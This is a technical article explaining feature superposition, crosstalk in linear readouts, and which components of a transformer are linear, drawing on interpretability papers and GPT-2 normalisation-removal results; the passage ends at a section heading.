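# Linear pathways in transformers and where superposed features can be read out

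## Features, directions and crosstalk

In superposition, a layer of a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as "the text is in French" or "the text mentions a dog". The idea became central to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, largely through *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which demonstrated it in very small networks. Superposition saves space, but when features share dimensions, a measurement of one also picks up some of the others. This contamination is usually called crosstalk or interference.

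### Activations, dot products and linear maps

At any point inside a network, the state of the computation is a list of d numbers, called the activations. This list is also a vector, an arrow in d-dimensional space with a length and a direction. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For two vectors of length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The dot product of an activation vector with a fixed vector of length 1 measures how far the activations extend in the fixed vector's direction.

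A map is linear if its output for u + v is the sum of its outputs for u and v, and multiplying the input by any number multiplies the output by the same number. Every linear map from one list of numbers to another is multiplication by a fixed matrix, and each number in the output is the dot product of the input with one row of that matrix. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, is not linear. Its outputs for 1 and −1 are 1 and 0, which add up to 1, but its output for 1 + (−1) is 0.

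A transformer, the standard architecture for large language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe how it processes a token in *Speech and Language Processing*. An embedding matrix turns the token into a vector of d numbers, a stack of blocks (from 12 to 96 or more) adds to that vector, and an unembedding matrix turns the result into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in a weighted sum of information from the current and earlier tokens, and an MLP or feedforward layer, which multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies an activation function and multiplies by a second matrix. Both layers add their output to the vector, which is why it is called the residual stream.

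The residual stream has few dimensions compared with the number of neurons that write to it and read from it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 50-layer model. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 about 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream, and about as many read from it afterwards. These counts don't measure what the stream contains, but if most of those neurons have something distinct to pass on, it is hard for them to avoid sharing dimensions.

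### Features as directions

There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since it includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. "A property that people can understand" is too narrow, because a network that predicts how proteins fold may well use chemical structure that no chemist has described. They worked with the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that it is slightly circular. A simpler definition is enough for the mathematics. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text, whether or not any model computes it.

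The link between features and activations is the hypothesis of linear representation. Each feature i has a representation direction aᵢ, a vector that the network adds to the activations in proportion to the feature's value zᵢ. With m features, the activation vector is

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

or x = Az for short, where the columns of the matrix A are the representation directions. Word embeddings supplied the early evidence: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes out close to "queen". The hypothesis says nothing about how hard a feature is to compute. Whether a text is in French is a complicated nonlinear function of its characters, and only the last step, from the feature's value to the activations, has to be linear.

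A space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually orthogonal directions. If m is larger than d, some of the m directions must overlap, meaning their dot product is not zero. The overlap can be small, because for any fixed tolerance, the number of directions that can be nearly orthogonal to one another grows exponentially with d.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of features as being in superposition if every feature overlaps with at least one other and some decoder, of any kind, recovers each feature with at most a small stated fraction of its variance unexplained. Overlap alone would be too weak a criterion because it would include directions whose values cannot be recovered.

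Superposition also differs from mixed neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, though the two often occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a rotation to show the difference in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still orthogonal, so a dot product along either one still returns its feature exactly. Rotation can change which features each neuron responds to, but not how much the feature directions overlap.

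### The crosstalk formula

The simplest way to measure feature i is to choose a readout direction bᵢ and take its dot product with the activations. Because the dot product is linear, it can go term by term through the sum above:

bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ(j≠i) zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

The first term, the signal, is the feature's own value times the overlap between its readout direction and its representation direction. The sum is the crosstalk. Inactive features have zⱼ = 0, so only the other active features contribute, each in proportion to its value and to the overlap of its representation direction with bᵢ. Each contribution can raise or lower the readout. If the activations also contain something that is not a feature, the readout gains a third term, the dot product of bᵢ with that remainder. As Vompa (2026) notes in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, rescaling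 the whole activation vector does not reduce crosstalk relative to the signal, since it multiplies both by the same factor.

If m exceeds d, no choice of readout directions can eliminate crosstalk for every combination of features and still read each feature at its correct strength. The overlaps bᵢ·aⱼ form an m-by-m matrix, with bᵢ·aⱼ in row i and column j. For perfect readouts, this matrix would have to be the identity, which has rank m. But it is the product of an m-by-d matrix and a d-by-m matrix, so its rank is at most d. At least one entry, on or off the diagonal, must therefore differ from the identity.

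Three features in a plane are enough to see this. Give them directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2), a₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Each pair has a dot product of −½. Elhage and colleagues identify this equilateral triangle as the optimal layout for three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1, so that x = a₁, and each feature's readout is its own direction. The readout of feature 1 is a₁·a₁ = 1, which is correct. The readouts of features 2 and 3 are a₂·a₁ = a₃·a₁ = −½, although both features are absent. The table adds the cases with more features active, all at value 1.

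| Active features | Activation vector | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two features are active, each reads at half its true value. When all three are active, the directions cancel and the activation vector is the same as for an empty input. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder of any kind can tell those two cases apart. The errors in the second row are milder, since they are all negative and a ReLU after the readouts would set them to zero.

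### Why sparsity helps

Superposition works because most features are absent from most inputs. A text is in one language, or perhaps two, and mentions very few of the things it could. Sparsity is the number k of features active on one input, which is small compared with m.

One effect of sparsity is to make bad collisions rare. Suppose that each feature in the triangle is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Then about 86% of inputs contain none of the three, 13.5% contain exactly one and 0.7% contain two. The fatal case, with all three active, occurs once in 8,000 inputs. Elhage and colleagues split the average error of their small networks by the number of active features in the same way, and the cases with none or one come to dominate as sparsity rises.

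Several features are always active at once in a wide layer, so it matters that their crosstalk stays small. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 1/√d. For d = 512, the width of the original transformer, that is 0.044. If 16 features are active at value 1, the readout of an inactive feature includes the sum of 16 such overlaps. Because their signs are random, the overlaps mostly cancel, and the sum typically has a magnitude of about √(16/512), or 0.18. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to about 0.7, which could easily be mistaken for an active feature.

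Vompa analyzes this gap between the typical case and the worst case, and also separates two kinds of error. An inactive feature receives crosstalk from all k active features, which can make it look present, while an active feature receives it from the other k − 1, which can hide it. The analysis assumes random directions, which training does not produce, and Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

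Crosstalk can be useful when features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it, on records of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. The learned directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped positively, so when both words occurred, each raised the readout of the other towards its correct value. In the extreme case, the values of all m features vary together so closely that they span no more than d dimensions, and a linear decoder can recover all of them. Prieto and colleagues use the term "linear superposition" wherever a linear decoder recovers a superposed feature to the stated tolerance. These results are consistent with the argument from rank, which concerns readouts that must work for every combination of features. The benefit depends on correlated features occurring together, so the readout for "Christmas"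 gets less help in a passage about "Christmas in July" that doesn't mention December.

### Representation is not access

Elhage and colleagues listed as one advantage of linear representations that they "make features 'linearly accessible.'" They reasoned that a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a dot product, so it can select a feature in a single step if the feature is represented linearly, but not if it is represented nonlinearly. Garg and colleagues cite this passage as an example of treating two claims as one, and they separate the two.

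In a linear representation, the activations x are a linear function of the feature values z, so x = Az. Linear accessibility concerns whether those values can be recovered linearly from x. It requires each feature to have a readout direction bᵢ such that bᵢ·x differs from zᵢ by less than a stated error ε on every input in a stated set, usually all inputs with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1.

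The triangle satisfies the first claim exactly but fails the second for any strict tolerance. Since the three directions sum to zero, their overlaps with any b₁ also sum to zero, so b₁·a₁ cannot be near 1 while b₁·a₂ and b₁·a₃ are both near 0. The choice b₁ = ⅔a₁ minimizes the worst error, giving readouts of ⅔, −⅓ and −⅓ when features 1, 2 and 3 respectively are active alone. The worst error is then one third, even if at most one feature is ever active. Adding a constant of one sixth to the readout halves the worst error, and no other choice of direction and constant makes it smaller.

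The 2022 paper says elsewhere that a dot product on superposed features picks up interference, which the model must tolerate or filter, so its "accessible" is best understood as "accessible up to noise". The separation lets us ask how much noise there is and how many dimensions are needed. The answer depends on the decoder. Garg and colleagues show that the width needed for linear access grows nearly with the square of k, while the width needed for nonlinear decoding grows only in proportion to k, up to logarithmic factors.

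A feature's readout direction can differ from its representation direction. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy". If their representation directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6, reading "cat" along its own representation direction picks up 0.6 of "happy". The readout direction (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and (0, 1.25) does the reverse. Crosstalk is small when each feature's readout direction has little overlap with the *other* feature's representation direction, even if the two representation directions overlap.

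Garg and colleagues prove that every feature can stay linearly accessible even when all the representation directions are almost parallel and each readout direction is almost orthogonal to its own feature's representation direction. This can't happen if all the vectors involved have length close to 1. Longer readout vectors also amplify any noise in the activations. The correction for "cat" and "happy" works because, with only two features in a plane, each readout can be orthogonal to the other feature's direction. A third feature in the same plane removes that freedom.

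Further linear processing cannot remove crosstalk. Multiplying the activations x by a matrix M changes each representation direction aⱼ to Maⱼ but leaves the values zⱼ unchanged. A readout b applied afterwards gives b·Mx, which equals the dot product of x with Mᵀb, so a linear readout could already recover the same information before the multiplication. A transformer contains a great deal of matrix multiplication and addition, interrupted at certain points by nonlinear operations. This raises the question of where in a transformer a superposed feature can be read, and by what kind of reader.

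## Which parts of a transformer are linear

Neurons, attention heads and the rows of the unembedding all begin by taking dot products with the residual stream, so the crosstalk formula applies to each of them, but they differ in what happens to the result. Elhage and colleagues noted in their 2022 paper on toy models that linear functions make up the vast majority of a neural network's computation. In a transformer, the exceptions are the softmax that sets the attention weights, the activation function in each MLP, the normalisation before each layer, and the final softmax over the vocabulary.

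Here, a layer counts as linear even if it adds a fixed vector, called a bias, as many layers do. A bias strictly breaks the definition of linearity, but it is the same for every input, so it adds no crosstalk.

### One forward pass

The model encodes each input token as a list with one entry per vocabulary item. The token's own entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying this list by the embedding matrix picks out one column of the matrix, so the lookup is linear. Some models also add a vector for the token's position.

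Adding each layer's output to the residual stream is also linear. In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) compares this running sum to vector symbolic architectures, an older family of schemes that store many symbols in one vector by adding them.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. The usual description joins their results end to end and multiplies by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021 that this equals running each head separately and adding up the outputs. What one head adds at position t is

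Σₛ αₜₛ O V xₛ

where xₛ is the stream at position s. The value matrix V compresses it to a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and the output matrix O expands that vector back to the width of the stream. The attention weight αₜₛ sets how much position t takes from position s.

The attention weights come from a nonlinear calculation. A query matrix acts on the stream at t, a key matrix acts on the stream at s, and the dot product of the two results is the score. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes this score as bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either stream vector while the other stays fixed. Doubling both vectors quadruples the score. The softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, so the weights add up to 1 and raising one position's score lowers the other positions' weights.

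An attention head is therefore not linear, but it becomes linear once its attention weights are fixed. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they run a model once to record its attention weights, then run it again with the weights held at those values. In a transformer without MLPs or normalisation, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

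In the MLP, the input and output matrices are linear and the activation function between them is not. Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron takes two different dot products with the input, usually passes one of them through an activation function, and multiplies the results. This would be nonlinear even without the activation function, because the product for a sum of two inputs is generally not the sum of the products for each input.

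After the last block, the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. The logits are therefore linear in the normalised stream, and the only nonlinear step after that is the softmax, which converts them to probabilities.

### Additivity and virtual weights

Because layers only ever add to the stream, its content before layer 20 is

x₂₀ = x₀ + (everything that layers 0 to 19 wrote)

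Suppose that layer 2 writes a feature with value z along the representation direction a. Then za is one term of this sum, and later layers can add other terms but can't change this one. If a neuron in layer 20 has input weights b, the dot product of b with the stream includes the term z(b·a), just as it would in layer 3. Depth alone therefore weakens neither the feature nor the crosstalk.

This depends on where normalisation is applied. GPT-2 and most later language models give each layer a normalised copy of the stream and leave the stream itself unchanged. The original 2017 transformer normalised the stream itself after every addition, which rescaled everything written earlier.

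The number b·a is a virtual weight: it acts like a direct connection between the two components, although the model has no such parameter. For whole layers, the virtual weights are the later layer's input matrix times the earlier layer's output matrix. The simplest case is the direct path from embedding to unembedding, which skips every layer. Its output can depend only on the current token, and Elhage and colleagues observe that it often stores word pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

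A later layer can remove a feature only by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues found suggestive evidence that this happens. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and have combined OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues, so they write back a negative copy of part of what they read. These components may delete information only in certain contexts.

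Deleting a feature through a linear pathway also removes part of any feature that overlaps with it. Suppose the feature's direction is a unit vector a, and an attention head attends only to its own position and subtracts the residual stream's component along a. The stream x becomes x − (a·x)a, so every other feature loses its component along a as well. This frees a dimension for later layers but doesn't separate the feature from those that overlapped with it.

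The rank limit on readouts also applies to virtual weights, so they can't all be set independently. The n-by-m matrix that connects m features to n readers has rank at most d. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) conclude in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when the features on both sides are in superposition, the weights between them are too. Useful connections then come with others that serve no purpose.

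In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) multiplied out all the virtual weights of a small trained transformer. It has one layer, 256 dimensions and no normalisation, so every path is a fixed product of matrices apart from the attention weights and the MLP's nonlinearity. They replaced the MLP with a trained substitute whose units are easier to interpret. The 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights in six families. Five of the families are linear, and the sixth, for the attention scores, is bilinear. On the direct path, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data.

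### One feature and three readers

For example, suppose a neuron in layer 2 writes the feature "the text is in French" at position s, with value 2 along direction a. The feature "the text mentions a dog" is also active at s, with value 1 along direction a′. We ignore normalisation for now.

An MLP neuron in layer 20 has input weights b, with b·a = 0.9 and b·a′ = 0.1. Its dot product with the stream is 1.8 from French plus 0.1 of crosstalk from the dog. Everything up to here is linear. The neuron then adds a bias of −0.2 and applies a ReLU, which gives an output of 1.7. In an English text about a dog, the dot product is only 0.1, the bias lowers it to −0.1, and the ReLU outputs 0. The nonlinear step removes the crosstalk in the English text but not in the French one, where the output would have been 1.6 without the dog.

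An attention head at a later position t gives position s a weight of 0.4. Through the value and output matrices, it adds 0.4 × OV(2a + a′), or 0.8 OVa + 0.4 OVa′, to the stream at t. The attention weight scales both features by the same factor, so it doesn't separate them. The matrix OV may make them harder to separate, because its rank is at most the length of the head's value vector. Features that were orthogonal in a stream of several thousand dimensions may overlap after passing through a value vector with 64 dimensions.

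The same feature can also affect where the head attends. Kamath and colleagues write the stream on each side as a sum of features and multiply out the score, which gives one term for each pair of a query-side and a key-side feature. With k features active on each side, there are k² terms, and the unwanted ones are crosstalk. The softmax exponentiates the whole score, including the crosstalk, so a score that is higher by 5 gets about 150 times the weight. A position whose score is only a little crosstalk can therefore get almost no weight if another position scores much higher.

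The logit for the token "le" is a readout along its unembedding row, u. If u·a = 0.5 and u·a′ = 0.05, the French feature adds 1 to the logit and the dog feature adds 0.05. The dog feature still adds 0.05 in the English text, because there is no activation function between the residual stream and the logit to remove it. After the final softmax, this multiplies the odds of "le" against a token that the dog feature does not affect by e^0.05, an increase of about 5%. The increase hardly matters if "le" has a very low logit, but it can matter if "le" and another token have similar logits.

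A token's logit is the sum of the contributions from all paths. Turner and colleagues show this with the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where their model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". The direct path contributes most to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three paths.

Deep models have too many paths to handle. At each layer, a feature can stay in the stream or pass through one of the heads. With 12 heads per layer, a feature that stays at the same position has 13 options per layer and about 138 billion paths across ten layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by describing the stream anew at every layer, so each connection spans a single layer. They do this with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express activations as a sum of a few learned directions. The drawback is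 that their attributions through the MLP are no longer linear.

### Normalisation

Layer normalisation, the version in GPT-2, takes the vector x at one position and computes

(x − μ)/σ × γ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's d coordinates, and γ and β are learned vectors that scale and shift each coordinate. Every step is linear except adding the bias β and dividing by σ. Subtracting the mean removes the stream's component along one fixed direction, and multiplying by γ applies a diagonal matrix. Elhage and colleagues fold these two steps and the bias into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves only the division by σ. A common variant, RMSNorm, omits the mean subtraction and keeps the division.

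Dividing each token's vector by a single number, σ, rescales the whole vector, so the ratio of signal to crosstalk stays the same. But it makes otherwise unrelated features depend on each other, because a strong feature raises σ, which shrinks the readout of all the others.

Normalisation also affects how well a fixed threshold works in the next layer. The table gives typical sizes for the same random directions in 512 dimensions, with every active feature at value 1.

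| Active features | Signal before | Crosstalk before | Signal after | Crosstalk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.18 | 5.7 | 1 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.35 | 2.8 | 1 |

When four times as many features are active, crosstalk doubles without normalisation, but with normalisation it stays the same and the signal shrinks. Normalisation doesn't remove crosstalk itself, but a later neuron with a fixed bias can then reject typical crosstalk however many features are active. When many are active, though, the neuron may also miss the signal.

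### Removing normalisation from GPT-2

Elhage and colleagues guessed in 2021 that transformers could work with a fixed scaling in place of layer normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this on all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced σ with a constant, its average over many tokens, which makes the operation linear. Replacing every σ at once damaged the model irreparably. They therefore replaced one at a time and trained the model a little further after each change, for 300 to 800 training steps in total. During this training, they also penalised differences in standard deviation between the vectors at different positions.

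The controls were copies of the models given the same further training with normalisation left in place. The table shows the average prediction loss (cross-entropy, where lower is better) on held-out text from OpenWebText, the dataset used for this training.

| Model | Original | Trained further, normalisation kept | Trained further, normalisation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
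| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

Compared with the control, which is the fair baseline, the modified models' loss was higher by 0.014 to 0.067. More training did not close the gap. On a second dataset, a filtered version of the Pile, their loss was 0.025 to 0.096 higher than the originals'. The filter removes sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as certain control characters. On the unfiltered Pile, the modified GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, against 2.4 for the original, because it failed completely on a very small number of sequences. Its median loss was close to normal.

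The results of Baroni and colleagues support the claim that a model without layer normalisation can do nearly as well on familiar text. This is slightly weaker than their conclusion that layer normalisation can't play a substantial role in language modelling. The original GPT-2 uses the division by σ in layer normalisation. Certain neurons in its last MLP layer have large output weights but shift all logits about equally, which by itself hardly changes the probabilities. They work by raising σ, which shrinks the logits and makes the prediction less confident. In the GPT-2 Medium without layer normalisation, holding the three strongest of these neurons at their average values had no effect on the loss. That model was also overconfident, although Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the effect of these neurons is only part of the reason.

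The experiment also measures how far normalisation departs from linearity. Researchers often estimate a head's direct effect on a logit by treating σ as fixed. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the actual effect of subtracting the head's output before the last normalisation. In the original GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average effect. In the modified model it was zero, because the two calculations are then the same.

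A second shortcut, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing part of the stream with activations from another prompt. That effect passes through all the later layers. The errors were about as large without normalisation as with it, which suggests that they come mainly from attention and the activation functions. These results are from GPT-2 models, and the loss figures may not carry over to much larger ones.

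### Linear for one prompt

Holding nonlinear quantities at their observed values can also make a model linear without retraining it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *Circuit Tracing*. For a given prompt, they record every attention weight and normalisation denominator and hold them constant. They replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute whose features are rarely active. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Correction terms make up for the substitute's errors on that prompt.

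The input to any feature t, before its activation function, is then a plain sum over the earlier features s:

input to t = Σₛ zₛ (bₜ·J aₛ)

Here the matrix J is constant for this prompt and depends on the layers and positions of the two features. It is a sum over all paths between them. Along each path, a step along the stream multiplies by 1, and a step through a head multiplies by that head's attention weight and its OV matrix. The recorded denominators add further scale factors. A feature that writes at several layers contributes one such term for each layer. The part of the connection that runs straight along the stream comes from a virtual weight that is the same for all prompts, while the part that runs through heads changes with the attention weights.

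This linearised model exactly reproduces all the activations and logits on the prompt itself. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but diverges from it elsewhere. The linearised model diverges from the real one because its attention weights and normalisation denominators are frozen. If a researcher strengthens a feature, the real model may attend to different positions, but the frozen attention weights cannot change. Similarly, doubling the entire residual stream leaves the output of a real normalisation step unchanged, but doubles the output if the denominator is frozen.

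To test how much this matters, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the linearised model and in the real one. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers, and were worse for the sizes of the effects than for their directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing denominators cause the errors in size. In their case studies, they also held the attention weights fixed in the real model, which makes those studies an easier test.

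For some prompts, what needs explaining is in the attention weights, which the linearised model freezes. Given a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally and a second one that breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The linearised model correctly attributes this to the earlier token "Sally" but doesn't explain why the heads attended to that token. Kamath and colleagues found part of the reason by splitting the attention scores into feature pairs. The heads responsible attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", only in those heads' score calculation, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. Their method explains the scores but not how positions compete in the softmax, and it must be adjusted for models that encode position by rotating queries and keys.

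Freezing hides the attention softmax's ability to suppress crosstalk. When a head ignores a position because the position's attention score is low, the linearised model shows only a small constant weight. The table therefore classifies each step by how it works in the running model. A step counts as removing crosstalk if it can reduce crosstalk relative to the signal in a way that no choice of readout direction could.

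| Component | Linear? | What reads it next | Can it remove crosstalk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lookup | Yes | All layers and the unembedding, through the stream | No |
| Residual addition | Yes | All later layers and the unembedding | No |
| Normalisation | Yes, except for one scale factor per token | Query, key, value and MLP input matrices; unembedding | No, but it changes how signal and crosstalk compare with later thresholds |
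| Query and key matrices | Yes, but the score that combines them is bilinear | Attention softmax | No |
| Attention softmax | No | Weighted sum of the value vectors | Yes, by giving a position almost no weight, which also removes the signal there |
| Value and output matrices | Yes, once the attention weights are fixed | All later layers and the unembedding | No |
| MLP input matrix | Yes | Activation function or gate | No |
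| Activation function or gate | No | MLP output matrix | Yes, by setting small inputs to zero or near it |
| MLP output matrix | Yes | All later layers and the unembedding | No |
| Unembedding | Yes | Final softmax | No |
| Final softmax | No | Choice of the next token | Partly: it makes low-scoring tokens negligible but keeps the order of the logits |

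## Why superposition does not pay on a fully linear path

Suppose a network writes m features into d dimensions, passes the result through any number of fixed matrices, and then estimates every feature with a linear readout. These steps multiply out to a single m-by-m matrix M. If z is the vector of true feature values, the estimates are Mz plus a constant for each feature. M has rank at most d, so some crosstalk is unavoidable when m exceeds d. This limit on the rank also sets a minimum for the total error.

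### The limit of d/m

If m features in d dimensions are uncorrelated and each has variance v, the squared error of linear readouts, summed over features and averaged over inputs, is at least (m − d)v. The features' total variance is mv, so linear readouts explain on average at most d/m of a feature's variance. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, that is 10%.

Shi and colleagues derive this bound from the rank of M. A geometric proof takes only a few lines:

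1. Treat the m estimates for one input as a point in m-dimensional space. The readouts are linear functions of d numbers, so this point can move in at most d independent directions as the input changes. That leaves at least m − d mutually orthogonal directions in which it never moves.
2. The true values z do move in those directions. If u is a direction of length 1, the variance of u·z is v(u₁² + … + uₘ²), which is v.
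3. Along each of those directions the estimate is therefore a constant, and no constant can predict a quantity of variance v with an average squared error below v. Adding up m − d directions gives (m − d)v.

The proof does not depend on how the network computed the activations. Even if they are a complicated nonlinear function of the features, the limit holds as long as the readout is linear. Getting below the limit requires a nonlinear step after the superposed activations.

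The relevant d is the width of the path at its narrowest point. If an attention head moves 4,096 uncorrelated features of equal variance through a value vector of 64 numbers, a linear readout can then recover at most 64/4,096, or about 1.6%, of their total variance, even if the features were orthogonal in the residual stream.

Sparsity does not raise the limit. A feature that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p). Making the features rarer shrinks the minimum error and the total variance by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove more generally that the error of a linear reconstruction depends on the distribution of the features only through the averages of the products zᵢzⱼ, so two distributions with the same averages give the same error even if one is much sparser. Correlated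 features are the exception, because a linear decoder can recover more than d/m of their variance.

### Principal components

If the features have unequal variances or are correlated, the same proof applies with one change. The estimates are still constant in at least m − d directions, and the error is at least the variance of z in those directions, which is smallest when they are the directions in which z varies least. The best linear path therefore keeps the first d principal components of z, the d orthogonal directions in which it varies most. Prieto and colleagues state this optimum for a linear autoencoder, along with the best constants, which replace whatever the network discards with its average value.

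For uncorrelated features with different variances, the principal components are the features themselves. The best use of d dimensions is therefore to give one to each of the d features with the largest variance and drop the rest. Suppose three features have variances 3, 2 and 1, and only two dimensions are available. Dropping the third feature gives a squared error of 1, while arranging all three in an equilateral triangle gives 1.64, even with the best linear readouts for that arrangement. If some errors matter more than others, the network should keep the features with the largest product of weight and variance, because weighting a feature's squared error has the same effect as rescaling the feature.

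Gradient descent finds this solution. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed networks with no activation functions, trained on squared error. They split the relation between inputs and outputs into independent modes, each pairing one input pattern with one output pattern at a strength s. For a network that reconstructs uncorrelated features, each mode is a feature. If aᵢ is the vector that writes mode i into the hidden layer and bᵢ is the vector that reads it out, training reduces

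Σᵢ (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ)² + Σ(i≠j) (aᵢ·bⱼ)²

The first sum strengthens each mode until it reaches its target. The second pushes the vectors of different modes towards right angles. With d hidden units, training can in principle settle on any d of the modes. For 20 modes and 5 hidden units, there are 15,504 such choices. Saxe and colleagues note that only the choice of the d strongest modes is stable, so a small disturbance moves the network away from any other. Adding more linear layers changes how the network learns but does not let it compute any new functions.

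Elhage and colleagues adapted this analysis to superposition. In their linear model, each feature's readout direction is its own representation direction, and each feature has an importance Iᵢ that weights its error. The loss is then proportional to

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |aᵢ|²)² + Σ(i≠j) Iⱼ(aⱼ·aᵢ)²

This follows from the crosstalk formula. The error in the readout of feature j is zⱼ(1 − |aⱼ|²) minus the crosstalk. When this error is squared, the products of different features average to zero if the features are uncorrelated with mean 0 and equal variance. Elhage and colleagues call the first sum the feature benefit. Its penalty is Iᵢ for a feature with no direction and zero for a feature with a direction of length 1. The second sum is the interference, which penalizes every overlap. They conclude that representing more features than dimensions is never worthwhile for a linear model.

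### When overlapping directions tie with orthogonal ones

"Never worthwhile" leaves room for ties. The table applies the loss above to three equally important features in two dimensions.

| Arrangement | Feature benefit term | Interference term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two orthogonal features, third dropped | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Triangle, directions of length 1 | 0 | 1½ | 1½ |
| Triangle, directions of length 0.82 | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |

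With directions of length 1, the triangle has a larger total error than dropping a feature. Shrinking the directions to √(2/3), about 0.82, makes every feature read at two thirds of its true value but reduces the crosstalk, and the total error falls to exactly that of dropping a feature. No choice of directions brings the total error below m − d, which is 1 here.

With uncorrelated features of equal variance v, every arrangement that uses all d dimensions reaches the same minimum loss, (m − d)v, if it has the best linear readouts. Those readouts recover everything in z except its components along the m − d directions that the encoding sends to zero, and each of these components has variance v, whichever directions they are. The arrangement affects only how the loss is divided among the features. Borobia and colleagues use a quantity called leverage, which in this setting is the share of a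 feature's variance that the best linear readout explains. The leverages sum to d. Keeping d features and dropping the rest gives the kept features a leverage of 1 and the dropped ones 0, while random directions give every feature a leverage close to d/m.

Features can have equal leverage and still be indistinguishable. Borobia and colleagues give the example of a code that cycles through the same d orthogonal directions, so that features 1, d + 1, 2d + 1 and so on share one direction. Every feature has a leverage of exactly d/m, yet no decoder can identify which feature in a group is active. Total squared error is therefore the same for these duplicates as for well-separated directions.

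Linda and Phil found the tie when their small networks failed to develop superposition, and they worked out several cases in a post on the forum LessWrong. With three features in two dimensions and exactly one active at value 1, dropping one feature, merging two features into one direction and using a triangle all have an expected squared error of ⅓. With four features in three dimensions, the tetrahedron ties in the same way at ¼. They suspected, but had not proved, that every embedding that uses all the dimensions gives the same loss when one feature is active. This follows from the argument above. Their readouts have no constants, so the averages of zᵢzⱼ replace the covariances. These averages are 1/m when i = j and 0 when i ≠ j, so the loss is (m − d)/m for every such embedding.

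When solutions tie, the one that training reaches depends on something else, such as the random starting weights or a small penalty on weight size. When Linda and Phil trained linear autoencoders on squared error with one active feature, the learned directions differed from run to run with no clear pattern.

### Squared error is a special case

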